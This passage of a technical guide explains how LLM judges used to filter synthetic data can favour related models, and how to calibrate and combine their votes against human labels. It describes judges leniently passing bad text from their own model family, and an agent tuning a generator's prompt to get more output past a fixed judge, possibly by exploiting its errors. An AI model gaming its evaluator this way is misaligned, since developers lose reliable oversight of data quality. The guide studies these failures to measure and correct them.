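Another explanation is familiarity, which researchers measure with perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model would have predicted most of its words. Koki Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it, so a judge could favour that text without recognising it as its own.

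Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%. This doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias, since clear writing may be both easy to predict and better. Familiarity also doesn't seem to explain all of the bias. Among the outputs most predictable to each judge, Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.48 on coding tasks, though only 1.03 on medical conversations.

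A judge can be biased towards a generator from another company. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. This similarity could matter more for a filter than whether the judge recognises the generator's style. If both models have wrongly learned that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, the judge will pass that answer whoever wrote it.

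### Preference leakage

Two models can also be related because one was trained on the other's output. Suppose a developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small open model, then has the GPT model judge new text from the small model. The small model may have picked up the GPT model's phrasing and mistakes. Dawei Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage. As Pombal and colleagues summarise their finding, judges can favour the output of models trained on the judges' own synthetic data.

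A judge can become related to a generator over the life of a pipeline. If a developer trains a new model on text that Claude wrote and later uses that model as a generator, Claude is no longer an unrelated judge. Building one model on top of another may have a similar effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of images and text, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. This is weak evidence, because nine or more positive results would occur about 7% of the time if each were a coin toss.

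The developer needs to know what each model was trained on as well as who released it. Companies don't always disclose their training data, so the developer will miss some relationships between models.

### Why stable rankings can hide a biased judge

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or hiding that they are machines. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also graded Claude models. To check for favouritism, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same replies. They compared the three judges on the same 89,866 items. For each item, a judge decided whether one reply broke one rule.

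The judges ranked the 29 models and variants almost identically. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was at least 0.96 for every pair of judges. But pairs of judges agreed on single items only 74% to 86% of the time.

The rankings are stable partly because the models differ so much. By Claude's verdicts, the best model broke the rules on 13.6% of items and the worst on 67.9%, so a moderate bias only moves a model past others with similar rates. If Gemini had wrongly passed ten more of every 100 replies from Anthropic's models, the violation rates of all seven Anthropic entries in its results would drop by ten points, and the new ranking would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original. In a filter, the same bias would let through ten more bad texts for every 100 texts an Anthropic model generated.

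Huang and colleagues also looked directly for judges favoring their own model family. Claude was more lenient than GPT-5.4 with every model, but the gap was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for the rest. Part of this difference appeared with any model that rarely broke the rules. After accounting for that, about 4 points remained for the Claude Opus models.

Even those 4 points may not reflect self-preference. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of 11.8 points between the two judges, close to the 11.2 to 12.8 points for the Claude Opus models. We also can't tell from a gap between two judges whether Claude is too lenient with models from its own family or GPT-5.4 is too harsh on them.

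The same project used Claude Opus 4.6 to filter out rewritten user messages that sounded unnatural. It passed 28.9% of the messages rewritten by Claude, 36.0% of those by Gemini and 40.8% of those by GPT-5.4. These rates show no sign of self-preference, although Claude's rewrites may have been so unnatural that an unbiased judge would have passed even fewer.

### How one biased judge affects the vote

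In the 10,000-text example, each of three independent judges passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones, and a majority vote passes 21.6% of the bad ones. Now suppose one judge comes from the generator's family and passes 50% of its bad texts. The other two both pass a bad text 9% of the time and split 42% of the time. The related judge decides only the split cases, so the majority's false acceptance rate is

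0.09 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.30.

The panel now passes as many bad texts as one unrelated judge would. The table assumes that the related judge still passes 90% of good texts.

| Panel and rule | Good texts kept | Bad texts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated judges, majority | 97.2% | 21.6% | 91.3% |
| One related judge of three, majority | 97.2% | 30.0% | 88.3% |
| Two related judges of three, majority | 97.2% | 40.0% | 85.0% |
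| One related judge of three, all must pass | 72.9% | 4.5% | 97.4% |
| Related judge removed, both others must pass | 81.0% | 9.0% | 95.5% |
| Related judge removed, one pass is enough | 99.0% | 51.0% | 81.9% |

An increase of 20 points is near the top of the range researchers have found. It is close to the 19 points that Roytburg and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, but Awuni and colleagues found family effects of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Both studies used head-to-head comparisons, in which Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference than in separate grading. If the smaller effects also occurred in a filter, they would raise the majority's false acceptance rate by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

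Overlapping errors would weaken the related judge's influence further. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found, the other two judges would split on about 26% of bad texts instead of 42%, though they would also both pass the same bad text more often.

### Choosing and rotating judges

The simplest remedy is to drop the judge that belongs to the generator's model family. A panel of three is then left with two judges and can tie, as it can when a verdict is missing. The last two rows of the table show that counting ties as passes does more harm than keeping the biased judge.

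A substitute from another family avoids ties, and it doesn't have to be as accurate as the judges that stay. In the example, the swap lowers the false acceptance rate as long as the substitute passes fewer than half of the bad texts. But Chen and colleagues found that better generators tend to be better judges, so the related model may be the best judge available. If it passes 25% of its own family's bad texts and the substitute passes 40%, the swap raises the majority's false acceptance rate from 19.5% to 25.8%.

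Removing related judges is more complicated with several generators, because each generator then gets a different panel. In a smaller test of longer conversations, Huang and colleagues had Claude grade the replies of GPT-4o and Gemini, while GPT-5.4 graded Claude's. GPT-5.4 is the stricter judge, so Claude's replies faced a higher standard. This did no harm because they only compared earlier and later replies graded by the same judge. A filter set up this way would discard more of one generator's text just because its judges were stricter, unless the developer set a separate cut-off for each panel.

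Rotating the judges at random spreads the bias but doesn't remove it. If a developer draws three judges from four families for each text, the generator's family is on the panel three times out of four, and the average false acceptance rate is 27.9%. Using only the three unrelated judges keeps the rate at 21.6%. Neither figure accounts for differences in skill between the judges.

Changing the panel also changes decisions for reasons other than self-preference. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge related to a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of contests. But removing any one model family from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of results.

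### Mixing generators, rewriting and reasoning

Using several generators makes the dataset more varied, but it reduces self-preference only if some of them are unrelated to the judges. Suppose three generators each write a third of the texts, and each belongs to the same family as a different judge on the panel. Exactly one biased judge then grades each text. The bias no longer favours one family's text over another's, but the filter still passes 30% of the bad texts. If only one of the three generators shares a family with a judge, the overall rate falls to 24.4%. That generator then contributes 41% of the bad texts that get through, although it wrote only a third of all the texts.

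Another idea is to paraphrase each text before grading, so that the judge can't respond to a familiar style. Mahbub and Feng tested whether synonyms and paraphrases remove self-preference in grading answers about long passages. Roytburg and colleagues revisited the experiment with the control for equally wrong answers and found no self-preference in two of the three judges. The third, Llama 4 Scout, had an excess of 6.5 points. Paraphrasing may therefore have little bias to remove in such a task.

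Rewriting has its own risks. The rewriting model can fix a mistake or introduce one, and then the grade no longer applies to the original text. Paraphrasing can also make the judges less accurate, as it did in one of Dev and colleagues' small tests. The developer has to choose a rewriting model that isn't related to the judges, or the familiar style may return. And if the generator and judge have learned the same factual error, changing the wording doesn't help.

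Asking the judge to reason before its verdict has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced judges' tendency to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, with their stricter control, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models seemed to become more biased. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, switching on reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio rose from about 1 to 1.6. A filter could still benefit, because a judge that makes fewer mistakes overall may also pass fewer bad texts from its own family, even if those texts make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

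## Setting rubrics and cut-offs against human labels

The earlier examples assumed that a judge passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. A developer has to measure these rates, usually by having people grade some of the texts the judge grades. Human labels can also guide the wording of the rubric and the choice of cut-off, but each job needs its own set of labels, because a rubric revised to fit certain texts will look better on those texts than on new ones.

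### Drawing and splitting the sample

The sample should come from the generator's unfiltered output, since filtered output is missing the good texts that the filter rejected. If the generator is good, a random sample contains few bad or borderline texts. The developer can include more by sampling texts with low and middling scores more heavily, but then has to weight each score group by its share of the whole pool.

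*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, shows how much weighting the sample can matter. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers graded those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts. DeepSeek matched the researcher on about three-fifths of the disputed answers and, after weighting, on 91.4% of all answers. Without weighting, the overall figure would have been about 77%, because disputed answers made up half the sample but only 8.4% of the pool.

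The human graders should use the judges' rubric but not see the judges' scores, which could sway them. Some texts should have at least two human graders, so that the developer knows how often people agree with each other.

The developer then splits the labelled texts into a rubric part, a cut-off part and a test part. They use the rubric part to find where the judges disagree with people and to reword the rubric. Once the wording is fixed, they use the cut-off part to compare pass marks and voting rules. They use the test part only to measure the finished filter's acceptance rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) similarly advises developers to tune a judge on data separate from the labels used for the final estimate. A developer who changes the filter after a poor test result needs new labels to test it again.

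Without a separate test part, a developer can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a rubric on the same 60 labelled texts, and each version would be right 80% of the time on new texts. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will typically get about 54 of the 60 right, or 90%. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

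Panels make this worse because they have more settings. Three judges with five possible cut-offs each and three voting rules allow 375 combinations. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the related point that a larger panel uses up more of the labels available for fitting and checking. With a few hundred labels, it is safer to compare a handful of combinations chosen in advance.

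### Fifty revisions of a judge's prompt

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes this kind of tuning in unusual detail, though for a single judge rather than a panel. The project inserted short first-person reflections into web documents to teach a model the values in a written constitution. A generator wrote the reflections, and Kimi K2.5 judged them.

Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections. They scored each reflection from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, voice and grounding in the constitution, then accepted or rejected it. The judge used the same rubric, but its verdict was calculated from its scores. A reflection passed if its mean score was at least 4 and no dimension scored 2 or below, so scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 would fail despite a mean of 4.25.

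The researchers held back a quarter of the documents from tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed changes to the judge's prompt, and the researchers checked them against the reviewers' notes, rejecting any that produced the right score for the wrong reason. About 50 revisions raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.55, by which point the judge and the reviewers agreed on about 80% of verdicts.

That improvement is hard to measure precisely, because the same prompt could give kappas about 0.13 apart on different runs, and the whole gain was 0.18. The researchers therefore tested one change at a time and ignored small differences in kappa. They were also still adding and discussing reviews while the prompt changed, and they call the resulting figures illustrative. The held-back quarter contained only about 20 reflections, so 80% agreement has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

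The researchers then froze the judge and used it to improve the generators. For each candidate generator, an AI agent produced reflections, had the judge score them, looked at the failures and revised the generator's prompt, up to about ten times. In the final comparison on 5,000 documents, the judge accepted 95.4% of the reflections by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 93.4% of those by the runner-up. Qwen then wrote 51.4 million reflections for the training data.

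The 95.4% acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality because the agent had revised Qwen's prompt to get more reflections past this same judge. Some edits fixed real faults, such as reflections that only summarised the document, but others may have exploited the judge's mistakes. Both kinds of edit raise the acceptance rate.

Suppose the judge still agreed with people on 80% of verdicts. It rejected only 4.6 of every 100 reflections, so at least 15.4 of the 20 disagreements would be reflections that it passed but people would reject. People would then have accepted only 75% to 85% of the reflections. The agreement rate may have risen or fallen during the tuning. To find out, the researchers would have needed people to grade a new sample written with the final prompt.

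### Choosing the cut-off

In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) checked a judge against human labels and tested how different cut-offs affected a trained model. They filtered the individual steps, such as clicks and typed text, that an AI agent took while using websites. OpenAI's o4-mini scored each step from 0 to 10, where 5 meant partly correct or not the best option. The researchers also graded 100 randomly chosen steps themselves.

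| | Judge: 5 or more | Judge: below 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 5 or more | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Human: below 5 | 11 | 37 | 48 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The precision is 36 of 47, or 77%. The true acceptance rate, also called recall, is 36 of 52, or 69%, and the false acceptance rate is 11 of 48, or 23%. The judge and the humans agreed on 73% of the steps, which gives a kappa of about 0.46.

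He and colleagues conclude that the judge errs mainly by being too strict, often rejecting exploratory steps that people would accept. However, 16 wrong rejections and 11 wrong acceptances are too few to establish this. The table counts a score of 5 as a pass, while the formula for their filter keeps only scores above 5, so the filter's precision may differ from 77%.

To compare cut-offs, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps selected with each cut-off, then measured how many web tasks it completed on the WebVoyager benchmark.

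| Cut-off | Success in one attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

A cut-off of 2 is clearly too low. Between 4 and 8, the results differ by at most 3.1 points and follow no consistent order, so the exact choice seems to matter little. Higher cut-offs also reject more steps, so more have to be generated to reach 100,000. He and colleagues chose 5 as a compromise. Few developers can afford a training run for every cut-off, but a test like this can show that a wide range of cut-offs works about equally well.

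Human labels can also show how much a stricter cut-off would gain. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) generated course reviews meant to express particular opinions, such as on workload or exam fairness. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how well each review supported its labels. Three annotators then read 300 of the reviews and, without seeing the generator's labels, marked whether each labelled topic was present. The last column of the table comes from the published counts.

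| Quarter of the sample, by judge's score | Average score, 0–1 | Topics people confirmed | Confirmed if the filter keeps this quarter and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 54.6% | 70% |
| Second | 0.42 | 71.1% | 75% |
| Third | 0.73 | 75.0% | 77% |
| Highest | 1.00 | 78.6% | 79% |

Dropping the lowest-scoring quarter raises the share of labels that people confirmed from 70% to 75%. Keeping only the highest-scoring quarter raises it to 79% but discards two-thirds of the remaining texts. Even among texts with a perfect score, people did not confirm about a fifth of the labels. This was a fairly easy standard, because they checked only whether the topic was present. When the opinion also had to match, the annotators agreed with only 38% of the labels.

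Some developers set the cut-off only by reading examples. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, generated advice conversations and stories that followed Claude's constitution. They read a pilot sample, then froze the minimum scores. Advice needed at least 9 out of 10 for alignment and 8 for realism, and stories needed at least 8 on both of their scales. Freezing the minimums prevents developers from moving them later to get a preferred result, but they can't calculate acceptance rates unless they also record a verdict on each example they read.

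Refusals and other filters, such as those for stock phrases and named AI products, caused most of the losses, even though these minimums sound strict. Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored the texts, so self-preference may also have raised the scores.

### An expert against two judges

Judges can reject most of the texts an expert would reject and still miss the errors that worried the expert. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) generated medical questions and answers to train clinical models. One clinician audited 60 items from an early version of the dataset and rejected ten. Two judges then checked the same items and flagged any that scored badly on at least one criterion.

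| Clinician's finding | Items | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 | passed 33 | passed 39 |
| Rejected | 10 | flagged 9 | flagged 8 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | found 5 | found 3 |
| Factual error | 6 | found 3 | found 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | found 2 | found 2 |
| Hallucination | 4 | found 1 | found 1 |

Used as a filter, Gemini would have raised precision from 83% to 97% but discarded 34% of the good items. Gemma would have raised it to 95% and discarded 22%. But each judge found only half of the factual errors and one of the four hallucinations, so they must have flagged many of the rejected items for other reasons. If the developers fix those other faults in the generator, the judges may catch a smaller share of the remaining bad items.

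The counts are very small, so nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. With only one clinician, the audit also can't show whether a second would have rejected the same ten items.

### How many labels are enough

For a random sample of *n* texts, the approximate 95% margin of error for a measured rate *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 200 texts, the margin of error is 4.2 points, so the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

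The true and false acceptance rates are less certain because each uses only part of the sample. If 140 of the 200 texts are good and 60 are bad, a true acceptance rate of 90% has a margin of error of 5 points, but a false acceptance rate of 30% has a margin of error of 12 points.

| Bad texts labelled | Margin around a false acceptance rate of 30% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points |
| 60 | 12 points |
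| 100 | 9 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points |

The formula doesn't work when the judge makes no mistakes in the sample. A judge that rejects all 30 bad texts in a sample could still have a false acceptance rate of about 10%. Reviewing the same text more than once also doesn't increase the number of texts sampled, so the 120 reviews in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cover only 83 reflections.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises researchers for often checking judges on convenient examples and rarely justifying the sample size. A developer can justify the sample size by first deciding how much error in the estimated false acceptance rate is tolerable, then labelling enough bad texts to keep the margin of error below that level.

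### Correcting a pass rate

Rogan and Gladen described the correction given earlier for a judge's pass rate in 1978, in work on medical screening tests. It subtracts the false acceptance rate and divides by the difference between the two acceptance rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. If a judge accepts 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones, its pass rate is higher than the true share of good texts when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. If only 30% of texts are good, the judge passes 48%.

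The corrected figure is uncertain because the acceptance rates come from a limited number of labels. If *g* is the estimated share of good texts, *t* the true acceptance rate, *f* the false acceptance rate, and people have labelled *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad texts, its margin is approximately

1.96 × √[(1 − *g*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *g*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*).

This assumes that the judge has graded so many texts that its pass rate is almost exact. In the 10,000-text example, one judge passes 72% and the corrected estimate is 70%. With 100 good and 100 bad labels, the margin is about 8 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 540 labels. Lee and colleagues describe about 200 labels as enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the pass rate in their example is 30%, equal to the false acceptance rate, so the estimate is zero and the interval extends only upward.

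People could also grade 200 random texts without using the judge. If 70% turned out to be good, the margin would be 6.4 points, smaller than with the judge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges could beat the human-only estimate on human votes from Chatbot Arena. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad texts must be right at least 85% of the time to have any advantage. The correction is more useful over many batches, because the developer can reuse the labels even if the share of good texts changes.

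Reusing them works only while the acceptance rates stay the same, and *MeditronFO* shows how this can fail. In the early audit, Gemini passed 66% of the good items and 10% of the bad ones. On a sample of the revised dataset, it passed 87.8%. Applying the correction gives

(0.878 − 0.10) / (0.66 − 0.10) = 1.39,

which would mean that 139% of the items are good. The same calculation for Gemma gives 121%. Chance errors in the small audit may explain part of this, but the dataset had also changed. It now included answers to questions from existing medical datasets, and the developers had fixed some of the faults. A result above 100% makes the problem obvious, but the same mismatch could just as easily have produced a believable wrong number.

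### Comparing the judge with individual annotators

Human graders also disagree, so a developer may want to know whether a judge is at least as good as another person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this, which needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla grade the same texts, and the test leaves out Anna. On each text, the judge earns a point if it matches Ben and Carla at least as well as Anna does, and Anna earns a point if she matches them at least as well as the judge does. Both earn a point when they tie. The judge beats Anna if a statistical test shows that

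judge's share of points > Anna's share of points − ε.

The margin ε allows the judge to be slightly worse, because it is cheaper than a person. According to *AltRA-Test* (2026), ε is usually 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for annotators with relevant skills and 0.20 for experts. The test repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla and corrects for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

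In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with six models on ten datasets, closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. Giving the judge examples helped on most datasets, but combining several judgments did not bring a similar benefit.

The test works poorly if many people each grade only a few texts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which was too few to tell whether the judge had outperformed any particular annotator. *AltRA-Test* avoids the problem by comparing the judge with the annotators as a group.

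A judge that accepts every text is useless as a filter, but it can also pass the test. Suppose 90% of texts are good, and three annotators each grade 90% of both good and bad texts correctly, with independent errors. The judge is also right 90% of the time, and on average it agrees with the other annotators as often as any one annotator does. With 100 texts and a margin of 0.15, it would almost always pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, but a filter's developer still needs to know what share of good texts and what share of bad texts the judge accepts.

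### Checking again after a model update

A cut-off set against human labels is specific to one version of a judge. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested 20 models as reviewers of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. The paper recommends checking any cut-off against current human decisions for each new version.

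A new version of a judge model can be more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave to research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The new version of Mistral-Small was also more lenient on average, but the larger problem was that about 93% of its scores fell on a single value, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed.

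Moving the cut-off can't fully correct for a model update that also makes the judge less accurate. Sunkavalli measured agreement with human essay graders using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Kappa fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but rose by 0.12 to 0.17 between two versions of Amazon's Nova.

The fixed set of texts that Sunkavalli suggests regrading after each update can also help distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the generator. If the verdicts on these texts stay the same while the filter's overall pass rate moves, the generator has probably changed. If people have labelled the set, their labels remain valid, so recalculating the acceptance rates requires only new calls to the judge, about 200 in Zhang and Yang's own check. For a panel, the developer should also recalculate the rates for the final vote, because updating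 a judge that often decides close votes can change many decisions.

The fixed set should stay private, since a new model may have seen published texts during training. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it reported recognising, when about five acceptances would have been expected. The developer also needs to add newly labelled texts from the current generator periodically, because a fixed set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of mistakes.

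## Turning a pattern of votes into a probability

Once a developer has measured the judges' acceptance rates, Bayes' rule converts a pattern of votes into the probability that the text is good. The calculation is easiest in odds. In the 10,000-text example, the odds that a text is good are 7 to 3 before any judge votes. Each judge passes 90% of good texts and 30% of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 3. A bad text is seven times as likely to fail as a good one (70% against 10%), so a fail divides the odds by 7.

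If *g* is the share of good texts, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

odds = *g*/(1 − *g*) × (*t*/*f*)^passes × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))^fails,

and the probability is odds / (1 + odds). Two passes and one fail give odds of 7/3 × 9/7 = 3, or 75%.

The table gives the results for all four vote counts. The last two columns show what happens if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, under the same beta-binomial model as before.

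| Passes | Texts, independent errors | Share good | Texts, φ = 0.39 | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,184 | 98.4% | 6,013 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 2,268 | 75.0% | 1,254 | 62.1% |
| 1 | 1,512 | 12.5% | 1,052 | 35.6% |
| 0 | 1,036 | 0.7% | 1,681 | 11.4% |

Even if the judges' errors are independent, a 2–1 pass only raises the probability from 70% to 75%, because one fail almost cancels two passes. The majority vote's overall precision of 91.3% doesn't show how weak a split pass is, because it averages over unanimous passes, which are right 98.4% of the time, and split passes, which are right 75% of the time.

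When the judges share errors, the formula gives probabilities that are too extreme for unanimous votes. A unanimous pass is less reliable than the formula predicts, as in Kohli's panel, and a text that every judge fails still has an 11% chance of being good. With shared errors, a text that passes 2–1 is more likely to be bad than a text that nobody has graded.

### Giving better judges more weight

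Judges differ in accuracy, so their votes should count differently. Each vote multiplies the odds that a text is good by some factor, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. If a judge passes good texts with probability *t* and bad texts with a lower probability *f*, a pass adds ln(*t*/*f*) to the log-odds, and a fail adds ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*)), which is negative. If the judge has the same accuracy *a* on good and bad texts, both weights have the size ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

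Suppose three such judges are right 90%, 75% and 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.2, 1.1 and 0.4, so the first judge outweighs the other two combined. A text that only the first judge passes has an 82% probability of being good, and one that only the other two pass has a 54% probability. A majority vote would keep the second text and discard the first, even though the first is more likely to be good.

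A weight based on few labels is unreliable, so Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, replaces *a*/(1 − *a*) with (correct verdicts + 1) / (wrong verdicts + 1). A judge that was right on 90 of 100 labelled items then multiplies the odds by 8.3, compared with 5 for a judge that was right on 9 of 10.

Li's formula uses one accuracy per judge, which suits comparisons between two answers in random order. It suits a filter less well, because judges are often much better at accepting good texts than at rejecting bad ones. Each judge in the 10,000-text example is right on 84% of texts, so the formula would multiply the odds that a text is good by 5.25 for each pass and divide them by 5.25 for each fail. Two passes and one fail would multiply the odds by 5.25 in total, which puts the probability that the text is good at 92% when it is really 75%. A filter should therefore use separate acceptance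 rates for good and bad texts.

### Estimating the rates without human labels

The Dawid–Skene method, one of the ways of combining votes that Kohli tried, dates from 1979. For a panel of pass-or-fail judges, it works like this:

1. For each text, take the share of judges that passed it as a first guess at the probability that it is good.
2. Average these probabilities to estimate the share of good texts. Then estimate each judge's acceptance rates, counting a text with a probability of 2/3 as two-thirds of a good text and one-third of a bad one.
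3. Put these rates into Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the example with independent errors, the first round estimates that 72% of texts are good and that the judges pass 88% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. Further rounds approach the true values of 70%, 90% and 30%. This works because judges with independent errors agree more often than chance only when their votes depend on the text's quality.

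If the judges share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Applied to the correlated votes in the table, it estimates that the judges pass 94% of good texts and only 16% of bad ones. It then gives a unanimous pass a probability of 99.8%, which is further from the true 94.1% than the simple formula's result. More texts don't fix this, because the error comes from assuming that the judges err independently.

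Tests on real judges have given mixed results. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Dawid–Skene with a plain majority vote on six datasets, using panels of small open models. Dawid–Skene was more accurate on three datasets, by 3 to 11 points, and less accurate on the other three. On two sets of comparisons from the PKU safety data, it scored about 55%, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

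In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested whether Dawid–Skene can identify which majority verdicts are likely to be right. On head-to-head contests from Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human choice 34% of the time. In the half of the contests with the most confident Dawid–Skene estimates, the majority still disagreed 22% of the time. The estimates were somewhat informative, but a developer who wants probabilities that match how often the verdicts are right needs human labels.

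### Platt scaling and beta calibration

With three judges, the simplest way to calibrate the vote is to count how many texts with each pattern people find good. If they find that 31 of 50 texts with a 2–1 pass are good, the probability for that pattern is 62%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. In the correlated example, finding 50 such texts would take a random sample of about 400. When there are more patterns, or the judges' votes have different weights, developers usually fit a smooth curve instead.

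Platt scaling stretches and shifts the raw log-odds *x*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *x* + *b*)).

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to minimise log loss on the labelled texts. Log loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the forecast probability of the correct label. If a text is bad, a forecast of 80% good has a log loss of 1.6, and a forecast of 98% good has a log loss of 3.9. When forecasts are overconfident, minimising log loss therefore makes *a* less than 1, which pulls the probabilities towards the middle.

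Beta calibration has a third parameter. If *s* is the raw probability, then

log-odds = *a* × ln(*s*) − *b* × ln(1 − *s*) + *c*.

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that beta calibration with *a* = *b* is the same as Platt scaling of the log-odds. When *a* and *b* differ, beta calibration can correct high probabilities more than low ones. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that Platt scaling can't leave already correct probabilities unchanged if it is applied directly to probabilities instead of log-odds. Beta calibration leaves them unchanged when *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.

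If judges make some of the same errors, treating their votes as independent can make the combined probability too extreme. Calibrating the probability after combining the evidence is an established way to correct this. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) does this with clinical features, combining them as if they were independent and then applying beta calibration.

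The next table shows the results of applying the methods to the correlated votes, assuming enough texts and labels to remove sampling error. Platt scaling and beta calibration take the independence formula's probabilities as input.

| Passes | Share actually good | Dawid–Skene, no labels | Platt scaling | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.1% | 99.8% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 62.1% | 84.5% | 72.1% | 66.1% |
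| 1 | 35.6% | 5.9% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| 0 | 11.4% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Both calibration methods remove most of the overconfidence, but Platt scaling still overrates a 2–1 pass by ten percentage points. Because these judges are equally accurate, Platt scaling has to raise the log-odds by the same amount for every extra pass, while the true steps are 1.5, 1.1 and 2.3. Beta calibration fits better but can't reproduce the small middle step either, because it can only produce certain shapes of curve. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes this as beta calibration's main drawback.

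These methods guarantee little beyond an average probability that matches the share of good texts in the data used for fitting. The probability for any one pattern can still be wrong. The methods also give the same probability to two patterns with the same raw score, even if one contains many more good texts.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the probabilities are poor. The developer sets aside *n* labelled texts that played no part in the fitting. For each one, the developer calculates

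score = 1 − probability given to the correct label.

With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, *q* for 90% coverage is the score in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. For a new text, the method then reports every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*, which can be "good", "bad" or both. If the new texts come from the same pool as the labelled ones, the reported set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

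In the correlated example, the overconfident probabilities from the independence formula give a *q* of 0.75. The method outputs "good" for three passes, "good or bad" for two, and "bad" for one or none. These sets contain the correct label for 90.8% of texts, which meets the guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not to each kind of verdict, and 21% of the texts labeled only "bad" are good.

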